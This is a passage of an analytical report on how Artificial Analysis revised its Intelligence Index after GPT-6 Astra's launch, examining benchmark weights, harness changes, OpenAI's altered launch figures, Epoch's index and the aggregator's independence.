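AA-Briefcase, the most heavily weighted addition at 15%, favoured Fable 5.1. According to *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, Artificial Analysis checks each piece of work against a list of pass-or-fail requirements. It then compares the work with another model's, separately for quality of analysis and for presentation, and combines all three results into one Elo score.

On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported AA-Briefcase Elo scores of 1,694 for Fable 5.1 and 1,685 for Opus 5, and three days later it placed Astra third behind them. Astra scored about 85 Elo points above Sol, or about 90 in the company's report of 9 September. If AA-Briefcase scores convert to index points the same way GDPval-AA scores do, 90 Elo points equal 4.5 points on the test and about 0.7 on the index.

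GDP.pdf, a test with a weight of 10%, favoured Astra. The data company Surge AI built it from 100 PDFs totalling 4,592 pages, and experts wrote 1,275 criteria for marking the answers. A model passes a task only if its answer meets every criterion for that task. Artificial Analysis reported that Astra passed 33.2% of the tasks, Sol 28.2% and Fable 5.1 26.2%. The test therefore gave Astra 0.70 more index points than Fable 5.1 and 0.50 more than Sol.

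This marking rule magnifies small differences. Each task has about 13 criteria. If a model met each criterion independently and with the same probability, the results would imply that Astra met 91.7% of the criteria and Fable 5.1 met 90.0%. Marking by the share of criteria met would have given Astra a lead of about 0.2 index points instead of 0.7. Real criteria are not independent, so these percentages are only illustrative.

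The GDP.pdf scores also changed within days. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the launch report as rewritten on 9 September, lists Astra at 31% and Sol at 27%. The company did not explain the change, which cuts Astra's lead over Sol on this test to about 0.4 index points.

### What version 4.2 cut or reweighted

Dropping GPQA Diamond slightly hurt Astra. OpenAI listed scores of 96.0% for Astra, 94.6% for Sol and 93.7% for Fable 5.1. At its old weight of 6%, the test had given Astra about 0.14 points more than Fable 5.1.

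The extra weight on AA-Omniscience helped Astra, but by less than its scores suggest. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model does not answer correctly. It was 92% for Sol, 72.6% for Fable 5.1 and 51% for Astra. The index subtracts this rate from 100, so Astra had 49 points, Fable 5.1 had 27.4 and Sol had 8. At a weight of 5%, this component gave Astra an advantage of 2.05 index points over Sol and 1.08 over Fable 5.1.

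However, most of that advantage was already in Astra's first score. At the old weight of 4%, this measure gave Astra a lead of 1.64 points over Sol and 0.86 over Fable 5.1. The reweighting added only 0.4 and 0.2 points to those leads. Astra was only 0.3 points ahead of Sol overall on launch day, so it must have lost most of its lead from this measure on other tests.

GDPval-AA was one of them. Fable 5.1 had the highest score the company had measured on it, 1,853, while Astra scored below Sol. Every 100 Elo points by which Astra trailed Fable 5.1 put it one index point further behind at the old weight of 20%, and half a point at the new weight of 10%. The weight of 𝜏³-Banking fell from 14% to 5%, so a ten-point gap on that test made a difference of 0.5 index points instead of 1.4.

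Coding matters less to the story, even though its share of the index also fell. LLMBase's *GPT-6 Astra (max) vs. Claude Fable 5.1* gives separate coding scores of 81.6 for Fable 5.1 and 76.9 for Astra. Fable 5.1's figure is exactly what two parts Terminal-Bench 2.1 and one part SciCode would produce, which matches their old weights of 16% and 8%:

(2 × 91.4 + 62.0) / 3 = 81.6

On that basis, coding accounted for 1.1 points of Fable 5.1's original lead. Version 4.2 weighted Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SciCode equally, at 10% each. Astra's best Terminal-Bench 2.1 score was 89.9%, at high rather than max effort, so its SciCode score was at least 50.9%. Under the new weights, coding therefore contributed between 0.7 and 1.3 points to Fable 5.1's lead, ignoring any effect of regrading.

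Version 4.2 reduced Fable 5.1's lead over Astra by about 2.5 points, or between 1.5 and 3.5 allowing for rounding. GDP.pdf accounts for 0.7 points of the reduction and the hallucination measure for another 0.2, while AA-Briefcase and the removal of GPQA Diamond widened the lead. Most of the rest of the reduction must have come from the other weight changes and the regrading.

It is unclear how much the regrading contributed, but such repairs can noticeably change an individual model's score. Artificial Analysis reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points from the August patch.

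### What version 4.3 replaced

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in fields including software, security, science and machine learning. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, and automated tests decide whether the model has passed. It reported scores of 59.1% for Astra, 52.0% for Fable 5.1 and 39.9% for Sol. The benchmark has a 10% weight in the index, so it gives Astra 0.71 index points over Fable 5.1 and 1.92 over Sol. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is equivalent to fewer than five of the 66 tasks.

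Terminal-Bench 2.1, the old version, no longer separated these models well. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that Opus 5 scored 89% on it, roughly level with Sol. By September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark*, Fable 5.1 led with 91.4%, about 1.5 points above Astra's best result. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), which used the same harness, Terminus 2, shows the opposite order, with Astra at 87.3%, Sol at 85.8% and Fable 5.1 at 85.0%. The two companies' disagreement about which model leads, despite using the same tasks and harness, is a good case for a harder test.

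Replacing Terminal-Bench 2.1 still helped Astra. In the company's own results, the benchmark had given Fable 5.1 an advantage of at least 0.15 index points over Astra at its weight of 10%. The new version gave Astra an advantage of 0.71 points, a swing of nearly 0.9.

AutomationBench-AA replaced 𝜏³-Banking. It gives models partial credit for the objectives they complete, as long as they break no guardrail. Astra scored 68.5% and Sol 60%, a difference of 0.43 index points at the benchmark's 5% weight.

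Fable 5.1 scored lower than Astra on this measure. The company compared Astra's result with 66.7% for Grok 4.6 and 62.2% for GLM-5.3, which were presumably second and third. If so, Fable 5.1 scored at most 62.2%, and the test gave Astra an advantage of at least 0.3 index points over it. The advantage was at most 1.8 points, because Fable 5.1 completed 32.1% of the workflows in full and so cannot have scored lower than that.

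### The change of harness

Version 4.3 changed both the Terminal-Bench tasks and the harness, which moved from Terminus 2 to mini-SWE-agent, so readers can't tell from the index how much of the swing came from each change. To separate the two effects, Artificial Analysis would have had to run the old tasks in the new harness or the new tasks in the old one.

Results on the old tasks show that a harness can change a score by about as much as the differences in question. On Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 both scored higher in their makers' harnesses than in Terminus 2. GPT-5.5 scored 5.2 points higher in OpenAI's Codex (83.4% against 78.2%), and Fable 5 scored 2.7 points higher in Anthropic's Claude Code (83.1% against 80.4%), though each score has a margin of error of about two points. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) describes an even larger spread for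 GPT-5.5, from between 81% and 83% in mini-SWE-agent to the 88.0% reported by OpenAI.

These figures suggest that the choice of harness could shift the gap between two models by a few points on the test, or a few tenths of an index point at the test's 10% weight. They do not show which way the September change pushed the scores, because they are for older models and mini-SWE-agent belongs to neither lab.

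OpenAI's launch post provides a rough check on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 results. It listed 57.9% for Astra, 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 37.3% for Sol. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is 2.1 points in those figures, compared with 7.1 in Artificial Analysis's own run, which would reduce the lead's contribution to the index from 0.71 points to 0.21. Astra's lead over Sol is about 20 points in both. The large improvement on Sol therefore looks robust, but the size of the lead over Fable 5.1 depends on who ran the test and how.

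### Adding up the contributions

The next table uses the weights from version 4.3. The last two columns show Astra's lead in index points, with a minus sign where it trailed. A dash means the company's written reports do not give enough information to calculate a figure. The table leaves out CritPt and AA-LCR for the same reason.

| Component and weight | Astra | Fable 5.1 | Sol | Lead over Fable 5.1 | Lead over Sol |
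|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase, 15% | – | 1,694 Elo | about 90 Elo below Astra | negative | about 0.68 |
| GDPval-AA, 10% | – | 1,853 Elo | about 45 Elo above Astra | – | about −0.23 |
| AutomationBench-AA, 5% | 68.5% | 62.2% or less | 60% | 0.3 or more | 0.43 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, 10% | 59.1% | 52.0% | 39.9% | 0.71 | 1.92 |
| SciCode, 10% | 50.9% or more | 62.0% | – | −1.1 to 0 | – |
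| GDP.pdf, 10% | 33.2% | 26.2% | 28.2% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy, 10% | – | 67.2% | 4 points below Astra | – | 0.40 |
| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination, 5% | 49% | 27.4% | 8% | 1.08 | 2.05 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 10% | – | 59.1% | – | – | – |

Fable 5.1's Elo scores date from 1 September, before the company reset the scales, and the SciCode figures predate the regrading. Sums like these never match the official totals exactly. Raschka, who breaks down the later version 5 the same way, notes that rounding and later changes to Elo scores cause small differences.

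Astra's leads over Sol in the last column still add up to about 5.75 points, close to the published gap of six. Astra had started 0.3 points ahead, so it gained roughly 5.7 points over the two revisions. The four new tests account for about 3.5 of those points, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 alone accounts for 1.9.

The calculation for Fable 5.1 is less complete. Astra made up about 4.5 points on Fable 5.1. Terminal-Bench 4.0, GDP.pdf and AutomationBench-AA added at least 1.7 points, and AA-Briefcase offset some of that gain. The new tests account for less than half of the 4.5 points, unless Fable 5.1 scored much lower on AutomationBench-AA than the 62.2% assumed here. The rest came from lower weights, removals and repairs among the old tests.

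Changes to the weights probably did much to close the gap with Fable 5.1. They are also the hardest kind of change to check, which makes it harder to assess the company's defence that every change stands on its own merits.

The tie also depends on how the tests are combined. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, a comparison from the time of version 4.3.2, gives both models 53 on the Intelligence Index but puts Fable 5.1 ahead on four indices for particular professions. Fable 5.1 leads 60 to 57 in strategy and operations, 58 to 52 in health care, and by one point each in law and finance. These indices draw on largely the same tests, but none includes Terminal-Bench 4.0 or SciCode.

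### The same shift in the Coding Agent Index

The Coding Agent Index, in which Artificial Analysis tests combinations of a model and a harness, moved in the same direction. At Astra's launch, Fable 5.1 led Astra 70 to 67. By 9 September, both scored 62. Opus 5 went from about a point ahead of Astra to two points behind, and Astra's lead over Sol grew from two points to seven.

Artificial Analysis had announced on 7 September that it would soon add Terminal-Bench 4.0 to this index as well. In the results two days later, Astra scored 56% on that test to Sol's 37%, and 62% to Sol's 54% on SWE-Atlas-QnA. It trailed Sol on DeepSWE, 68% to 72%. Astra's index score of 62 is the simple average of its three results. Terminal-Bench 4.0 accounts for about six points of Astra's lead over Sol, which is most of it.

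The second tie therefore adds little independent support for the first, since the same new test helped to produce both. It does provide some evidence about the effect of the harness, because Astra was 19 points ahead of Sol both in Codex, which was used for this index, and in mini-SWE-agent, which was used for the Intelligence Index.

### Coincidences that look suspicious

In its original launch report, Artificial Analysis scored Astra below Sol on four tests: GDPval-AA, 𝜏³-Banking, SciCode and AA-LCR. Within four days, it resampled GDPval-AA, replaced 𝜏³-Banking, and regraded SciCode and AA-LCR. The four tests' combined weight in the index fell from 48% to 30% in version 4.2 and 25% in version 4.3.

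This is less striking given how many tests changed. The company altered, replaced or removed six of the nine original tests, not counting changes in weight. If it had picked six at random, it would have had about a 12% chance of including all four of Astra's weak tests. But the choice was not random. Tests in which models write code, handle long documents or produce office files are harder to grade than multiple-choice questions, so more can go wrong. The company had also updated the graders for 𝜏³-Banking and AA-LCR in August, before Astra came out.

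The repairs did not remove all of Astra's weaknesses either. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis still reported Astra about 45 Elo points below Sol on GDPval-AA. It noted that Astra took only 24 turns per task, against 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1.

The halving of GDPval-AA's weight also looks awkward because of its timing. The test uses a dataset that OpenAI created to measure economically valuable work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that OpenAI's launch materials left the benchmark out, and Artificial Analysis cut the weight of its own version the day after the launch. But the cut fits Artificial Analysis's preference for private tests, and it made the index less dependent on a dataset from one of the labs it ranks.

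Both tests added in version 4.3 were versions of benchmarks in OpenAI's launch post, where Astra had led on each, so their effect was easy to foresee. OpenAI had listed AutomationBench scores of 41.4% for Astra and 31.4% for Fable 5.1. Zapier, which owns the benchmark, had celebrated Astra's result as its highest ever in a launch-day message reproduced in eChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench*. On Astra's model page that day, Artificial Analysis already listed AutomationBench-AA among the tests it ran outside the index, along with EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA, another test of business operations that it could have added instead.

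That same listing supports the company because it shows that AutomationBench-AA existed before the dispute. The overlap with the launch post is also weaker evidence than it appears. OpenAI's tables contain about 40 rows, including one for GPQA Diamond, which Artificial Analysis removed even though Astra was ahead on it. The two tests added in version 4.2, AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, are not in those tables.

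Anthropic's models had also done well on the same families of tests. When Opus 5 came out in July, it led both Terminal-Bench 3.0 (43.5%) and AutomationBench (26.2%), according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Anyone choosing these benchmarks in early August would have expected them to help Anthropic. Later results on Terminal-Bench 4.0 do not point to a lasting advantage for OpenAI either. Artificial Analysis's *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second with 65.2%, both ahead of OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

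### Choices that worked against Astra

Scores generally fell and Anthropic ranked first under version 4.2, but Astra could still have gained on other models, so these results are weak evidence of whether the changes favoured it. Several of Artificial Analysis's specific choices are more informative.

Artificial Analysis gave the most weight to AA-Briefcase, a test that favours Anthropic. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 were the top two on it when it entered the index, and Claude models hold the first six places on a later leaderboard that includes models from November. The company also raised the weight of SciCode from 8% to 10%, although Astra had scored below both Fable 5.1 and Sol on that test.

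Artificial Analysis reduced Astra's advantage over Sol by awarding partial credit on AutomationBench-AA. OpenAI reported that Sol completed 18.1% of workflows in full and that Astra's rate was 23 percentage points higher. Zapier put Sol's rate at 28.8%, which reduces the lead to 13 percentage points. At a weight of 5%, these leads would have been worth 1.2 or 0.6 index points. With partial credit, Astra's lead was worth 0.4 index points.

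The private tasks also offer some protection. Astra completed 41.6% of the private workflows in the company's run, almost the same as the 41.4% in the launch post. If the launch figure came from public tasks, the match suggests that familiarity with them had not inflated it. But Zapier may have used its private tasks for both figures, in which case the match shows only that two testers got nearly the same result. A private test set also doesn't stop the index's owner from choosing a test whose scores it already knows.

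If Artificial Analysis had wanted to use OpenAI's launch post to raise Astra's score, Terminal-Bench-Science would have been a better choice than Terminal-Bench 4.0. OpenAI listed Terminal-Bench-Science scores of 64.6% for Astra, 52.6% for Fable 5.1 and 22.4% for Sol. At a weight of 10%, those scores would have given Astra 1.2 index points over Fable 5.1 and 4.2 over Sol, far more than Terminal-Bench 4.0 did on OpenAI's figures. Artificial Analysis did not add Terminal-Bench-Science until version 5, seven weeks later.

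## Whether the first score misjudged the model

Artificial Analysis had a much better reason to revise its index quickly if Astra's first score was misleading. The users who complained about that score assumed that Astra was clearly better than Sol, and evidence from outside the company mostly supports this. The same evidence gives less support to the tie with Fable 5.1 that the second revision produced.

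### What the nine original tests missed

The score of 61 accurately summarized the tests it was based on. Astra's unrounded lead over Sol was 0.3 points, well within the margin of error, so "equal" was a fair description.

Marking errors cannot explain much of the difference between the first score and the later ones. The company corrected the marking of SciCode and AA-LCR, which together made up 14% of version 4.1.1. Those corrections alone would have raised Astra's lead over Sol from 0.3 to 4 points only if Astra had gained about 26 points more than Sol on each test. The company also resampled GDPval-AA, but Astra still trailed Sol on it.

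The mix of tests is a more likely explanation. The index had contained no dedicated mathematics test since January, and mathematics is one of Astra's greatest strengths. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of exceptionally hard problems, OpenAI reported 97.6% for Astra and 83.0% for Sol. A fifth of the index came from GDPval-AA, on which Astra scored lower than Sol.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best outside check is the Epoch Capabilities Index, because a different organisation chose its benchmarks and nobody sets their difficulty by hand. According to Epoch AI, a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, and the most informative benchmarks count for more. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses no information about time or computing power, so a model doesn't score higher than its predecessor just for being newer.

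On this index Astra scored 166, Fable 5.1 164 and Sol 162. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that rate, Astra's lead over Sol equals about three and a half months of progress. Epoch's trend line was at 165.3 on the day Astra launched, so Astra did about as well as expected for a new leading model.

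These scores are uncertain by several points. In data from 1 September, two days before the launch, Epoch's 90% interval was 158.7 to 164.4 for Sol and 159.3 to 165.8 for the older Fable 5. If Astra's and Sol's scores each have an independent error of about three points either way, the gap between them is uncertain by √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. That is slightly more than Astra's lead over Sol and twice its lead over Fable 5.1.

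The uncertainty in the gaps between models is probably smaller, because part of the error comes from estimating how hard the benchmarks are, and a mistake there affects all the leading models in much the same way. Astra's lead over Sol is therefore probably real, but its lead over Fable 5.1 could easily be due to chance.

The scores also change when Epoch refits the index. Sol had 161.1 in the 1 September data and 162 in Lee's breakdown. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that the group switched on 4 November to a new statistical method that lets it compare models directly. Later scores for Astra may therefore differ from 166 even if nobody has retested it.

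Lee's breakdown probably appeared between 3 and 18 September. It is not among the ten newest entries in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the oldest of which is from 18 September. It may have come out after both revisions, so it doesn't show what Artificial Analysis knew when it made them.

The index is also not wholly independent of the companies it ranks. Epoch AI takes some scores from developers' own reports and acknowledges that developers may publish only their best ones. It reduces this bias by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards. It also leaves out tests scored by Elo ratings, including GDPval-AA as Artificial Analysis runs it. That omission helps Astra slightly relative to Sol. A deficit of 45 Elo points would have lowered Astra's score on version 4.1.1 by about 0.45 points.

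In Epoch's breakdown by field, Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics. This means that its results on mathematics benchmarks were what Epoch would expect from a model with a general score of 170. In software engineering it scored 164, three points behind Fable 5.1.

Artificial Analysis added four tests in September, none of them in mathematics, so Epoch's results support a higher overall place for Astra but not these particular changes. In software, the two companies' results conflict, since Astra beat Fable 5.1 by seven percentage points when Artificial Analysis ran Terminal-Bench 4.0.

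Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers, could not settle the question of Astra's general ability in early September because it had rated the model only for web development.

### OpenAI's launch figures and their revision

OpenAI's own figures favour Astra most of all. In its launch tables, Astra leads Sol on all 38 rows that give scores for both models, and leads Fable 5.1 on 15 of the 17 rows where Fable 5.1 has a score. The exceptions are the Intelligence Index and Humanity's Last Exam with tools, on which Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% and Astra 57.2%.

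The result is this one-sided partly because of which benchmarks OpenAI chose. The tables omit the four tests on which Artificial Analysis had originally placed Astra below Sol.

The testing conditions also varied. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to write "clean, mergeable code" and avoid creating too many test files. OpenAI said the instruction resembles one Astra receives in Codex, its coding tool, and that it had not optimised the wording for the test. Astra led Fable 5.1 by only 53.3% to 50.9% on the main version of FrontierCode, so the instruction might account for the difference.

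OpenAI then changed several published figures. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post. OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, withdrew it, and put it back later that afternoon with different numbers. The last column of the table comes from a later copy of the post.

| Result | First version | Changed to | Later copy |
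|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, Sol (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026), Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
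| HealthBench Professional, Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

The FrontierMath changes helped Astra most, briefly widening its lead over Fable 5.1 from about 10 points to nearly 20. When Forlini wrote on 4 September, OpenAI had raised Fable 5.1's score back up to 83%, and it later restored the original figure. Other changes helped Astra's rivals. Sol's score on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, temporarily doubled, and both Claude models gained on HealthBench, a test of health questions.

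An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run. The company said it made the fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance available to users. It said Sol's 11.5% on ExploitBench came from a reasoning level that OpenAI did not sell.

Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were more sceptical. They told Forlini that a company can rerun tests under different conditions very quickly and that this helps its marketing. They also criticised OpenAI for publishing barely any detail about its hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes but wanted companies to explain what had changed in the test.

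Such changes look larger on a test with few problems. The FrontierMath scores in the table are close to whole numbers of correct answers out of 41. If the test had 41 problems, the fall from 87.8% to 78% was a difference of four problems.

None of the changes put Astra behind a model it had been leading, but they are a reason to distrust the exact size of its leads, particularly on tests that only OpenAI has run.

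### Why version 5 is not independent confirmation

Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second in version 5 of its index, published on 27 October. Astra scored 57, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol at 55. GPT-6.1 Sol is newer than the Sol model Astra tied with in September, and the announcement gives no overall score for that older model or for Fable 5.1. If the three models it names are the top three, Fable 5.1 scored at most 55, and Astra led it by about two points or more.

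The same company chose the tests, and by then it had known Astra's results for weeks, so this doesn't independently confirm that Astra belonged at the top. The four tests it had added in September still made up 35% of the index, and anyone who doubts those choices has the same reason to doubt that share of version 5.

Astra's largest new advantage was also predictable. It came from Terminal-Bench-Science, which has a 15% weight in the index and on which OpenAI had reported a large lead for Astra at launch. Those launch scores would contribute 1.8 index points to Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 and 6.3 to its lead over the older Sol. The 1.8 points are nearly as large as the smallest total lead over Fable 5.1 consistent with the version 5 scores.

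Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave GPT-6.2 Sol 57 points in November, the same score as the original Astra, at about 15% of Astra's cost per task. Readers who see Astra level with "Sol" on a current leaderboard are therefore seeing a different comparison from the one that caused the dispute.

### How the sources can disagree without being wrong

Changing the questions or tools can reverse a ranking. Fable 5.1 beat Astra by nearly eight points in OpenAI's figures for Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Artificial Analysis scored Astra at 64% and Fable 5.1 at 60% on HLE-Diamond, the refined set of 1,000 questions in version 5.

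Weights can do the same even when everyone accepts the scores. In OpenAI's tables, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 9.8 points on FrontierMath and trails it by 7.8 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. An index that weighted the two tests equally would put Astra one point ahead. If Humanity's Last Exam counted for 60% instead, Fable 5.1 would lead by about 0.8 points:

0.4 × 9.8 − 0.6 × 7.8 = −0.76

The harness matters most in long tasks, where a model has to keep track of what it has worked out. Buntz explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026) that the OpenAI harness that raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score to 99.9% preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls. The standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the higher one shows what Astra can do with software built for it. According to Forlini, even the lower score was far above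 that of any other publicly available model at the time.

Effort settings are another source of disagreement. In version 5 of the index, Astra scores 57 at max effort, 55 at the next two settings, 52 at medium and 43 at low. Artificial Analysis uses max effort for its headline comparison, whereas OpenAI's tables use each model's best score at any setting. These methods can give different results because more effort does not always help. For example, Astra's leading version 5 score on the physics test CritPt came at high effort rather than max.

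This may partly explain why the companies disagree about DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. OpenAI reported 74.1% for Astra and 72.7% for Sol, but Artificial Analysis tested both models at max effort and found Astra four points behind Sol.

Models do different amounts of work even at the same nominal setting. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured about 27,000 output tokens per task for Astra at max effort on version 4.3 and 78,000 for Fable 5.1. A test that rewards long, thorough work may therefore favour Fable 5.1, while a limit on time or cost would favour Astra.

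### Better than Sol, and equal to Fable 5.1

The claim that Astra is better than Sol has broad support. Astra scores four points higher on Epoch's index and leads on every row that lists both models in OpenAI's tables, and Artificial Analysis found a large gain on harder terminal tasks. None of these results is conclusive alone, but they come from different organisations and cover a wide range of work.

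Astra still scored below Sol on the office-work test GDPval-AA and did worse at presenting its work in AA-Briefcase. The first index result was a poor guide to Astra's general ability, but it reflected these real weaknesses, so a business that mainly wanted finished documents and slides had good reason to take it seriously.

The claim that Astra equals Fable 5.1 is weaker. Artificial Analysis put Astra 4.5 points behind on version 4.1.1, level on version 4.3 and probably ahead by about two points or more on version 5. Epoch puts Astra two points ahead overall, which is within the margin of error, but Fable 5.1 scores higher in its software engineering results. Astra does better in OpenAI's tables, but OpenAI chose the tests.

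The evidence is consistent with the two models having similar general ability but different strengths, and a tie is one of several reasonable ways to score them. Fable 5.1's original lead came from tests on which it did better, and different weights could restore that lead. The evidence therefore does not show that the lead was a mistake the way the tie with Sol appears to have been.

The two models differ more clearly in cost than in any of these scores. Artificial Analysis put the average cost per task on version 4.3 at $3.26 for Astra and $7.63 for Fable 5.1, both at max effort.

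## What the episode shows about the influence of aggregators

Artificial Analysis's first result, that Astra was level with Sol, stayed on its leaderboard for one day, but it had already spread by then. Willison quoted it on launch day, and Techmeme, a site that collects technology headlines, listed it. Within two days, headlines appeared saying that Astra had barely improved on its predecessor.

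Willison's post helps explain why a score like this gets attention. Willison had not yet tried Astra, which OpenAI was releasing to a limited set of organisations first. Most of the figures available that day came from OpenAI, and Forlini found that the company was still changing some of them. Artificial Analysis was the only outside tester Willison cited that placed Astra behind a rival.

The major gains in the company's original headline were in its Coding Agent Index, but its first chart showed Sol and Astra both at 61. Programmers in an online forum noticed the mismatch, and one described the company's benchmark as the only one so far with lacklustre results.

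Artificial Analysis announced the later tie with Fable 5.1 and put it at the top of the rewritten launch report, but no major news outlet appears to have run a story on it. Version 4.3 of an index is less newsworthy than a new flagship model. People who read only the launch coverage would still have thought Astra was five points behind.

Some people who followed the revisions misread them. One summary of version 4.2 said Astra's score had risen by four points, but it had dropped from 61 to 55, and the four points were Astra's lead over Sol.

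Copies of the index cause similar confusion. *AA Intelligence Index*, a page from the advisory firm MEO Advisors, ranks 85 models by their scores as of 7 June 2026, with GPT-5.5 second on 60.2. Nine days later, Artificial Analysis released version 4.1 of the index, on which GPT-5.5 scored 55. Anyone who compared the June table with Astra's score of 53 in September would conclude that OpenAI's new flagship was seven points worse than a model two generations older.

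### Evidence that the index affects decisions

Aggregators most clearly affect how AI labs present their models. OpenAI's launch post left out individual tests on which Astra had done badly but kept the Intelligence Index, presumably because readers would look for it. Anthropic had Artificial Analysis help evaluate Fable 5.1 before release, so the model's score was ready for the launch.

The index may also affect what labs build. In a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), chief executive Micah Hill-Smith said that labs target whatever testers measure, but did not accuse the labs of training on the test questions. Researchers who know that a skill will be scored can find many legitimate ways to improve it, and the improvement may not carry over to other work. The interview's example was competition mathematics, at which models had become exceptional with only some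 benefit for everyday coding.

Artificial Analysis designed AA-Omniscience partly to use this influence. Most tests reward only correct answers, so a model loses nothing by guessing. AA-Omniscience originally deducted a point for a wrong answer and nothing for "I don't know". Hill-Smith said the company wanted to change the incentives for labs. The large drop in hallucination from Sol to Astra is the kind of change it hoped for, but is weak evidence that the index changed OpenAI's priorities. OpenAI also had its own hallucination test, and customers complain about invented answers whether or not anyone scores them.

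There is less evidence about buyers. Artificial Analysis says that thousands of enterprises refer to its site every day when choosing AI technologies, but this doesn't show how many choose differently because of it. Hill-Smith also described start-ups that use the data heavily because they run several models at once and often switch between them. His account is more specific, but those start-ups look at speed and price as well as intelligence, and both claims come from the company itself.

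Any rise in Astra's share of use after the September revisions would be weak evidence that buyers follow the index. The revisions erased Fable 5.1's lead without any change to either model, so if buyers followed the index, Astra's share should have risen after 7 September. But OpenAI was making Astra available to paying ChatGPT users and through its API in the same few days, so its use would have grown anyway. Many buyers could not have chosen Astra while its first score was current.

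Investors see the scores. 24/7 Wall St. published them in September, and Artificial Analysis lists J.P. Morgan and the US Federal Reserve System among the institutions that have publicly cited it. But a citation in a bank's report doesn't show that anyone traded on the scores. Anthropic offered shares in November 2026, about three weeks after version 5 put a Claude model in first place, but there is no public sign that the ranking affected demand.

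### What "independent" means here

Artificial Analysis calls itself independent, which its founders said in the Latent Space interview means that nobody pays to appear on the public site and nobody can pay for a better result. The company also runs the tests itself, because labs prompt their own models in ways that raise their scores. Hill-Smith recalled that Google once used 32 worked examples per topic to get Gemini 1.0 Ultra a higher score than GPT-4 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

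Artificial Analysis may earn money from the labs it ranks. In January 2026 it had just over 20 staff, and its two main groups of customers were businesses that subscribed to its reports on choosing and running AI, and companies that built AI products and paid for private benchmarking. On its enterprise page, it invites model labs to ask about "private benchmarking and launch support". It does not appear to publish which labs have bought these services or what share of its revenue they provide.

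A tester with such customers has a reason not to upset them, but also a reason not to favour one of them, because the others would object. Hill-Smith made a similar point, saying that labs accept the company's checks because each wants to know that its competitors cannot manipulate the results. This rivalry is a reasonable protection against the company helping OpenAI at Anthropic's expense, but it protects less against practices that suit all the big labs, such as private testing before a launch.

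Artificial Analysis's best-known check is its "mystery shopper" policy. A lab may give the company private access to a model before release, and the company cannot be sure that customers will later get the same model. It therefore opens accounts that do not use its own web domain and repeats the tests without the lab knowing who is running them. This should catch a lab that supplied a stronger model for testing than it sells. However, the company can only run the check once the model is on public sale, after the launch-day score has spread, and the check cannot detect a model tuned to do well on the tests.

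It is unclear who pays for the testing. The podcast's host asked whether labs give the company discounts, but the conversation turned to private connections before there was a clear answer. Co-founder George Cameron said that the published cost of running the index assumes each test is run once, and that repeats make the real cost much higher. The published cost for Astra was about $3,000, so free access to models could be worth a fair amount to a small company.

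The AI judges are another possible source of bias, because a model may prefer answers that resemble its own. In January, Artificial Analysis used a single Google model to judge GDPval-AA and said it had found no such preference. According to its methodology, AA-Briefcase now has panels of three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Only one judge decides each comparison, and the company balances how often it uses each judge. A judge that favours its own model family can therefore still decide a comparison, but it has less effect on the final rating.

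The company's backers have ties to the industry too. It went through AI Grant, a start-up programme run by Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who also funded its seed round. Its website lists six other backers: Andrew Ng, Adam D'Angelo, Clem Delangue, Guillermo Rauch, Charlie Songhurst and Shawn Wang, known as swyx. D'Angelo joined OpenAI's board in 2018, and Friedman and Gross went to work for Meta in 2025. Wang hosted the interview in which the founders described their safeguards. The site does not list the size of the investments or any rule for handling such conflicts. None of this shows that a backer has influenced a score, and the ties are to competing companies.

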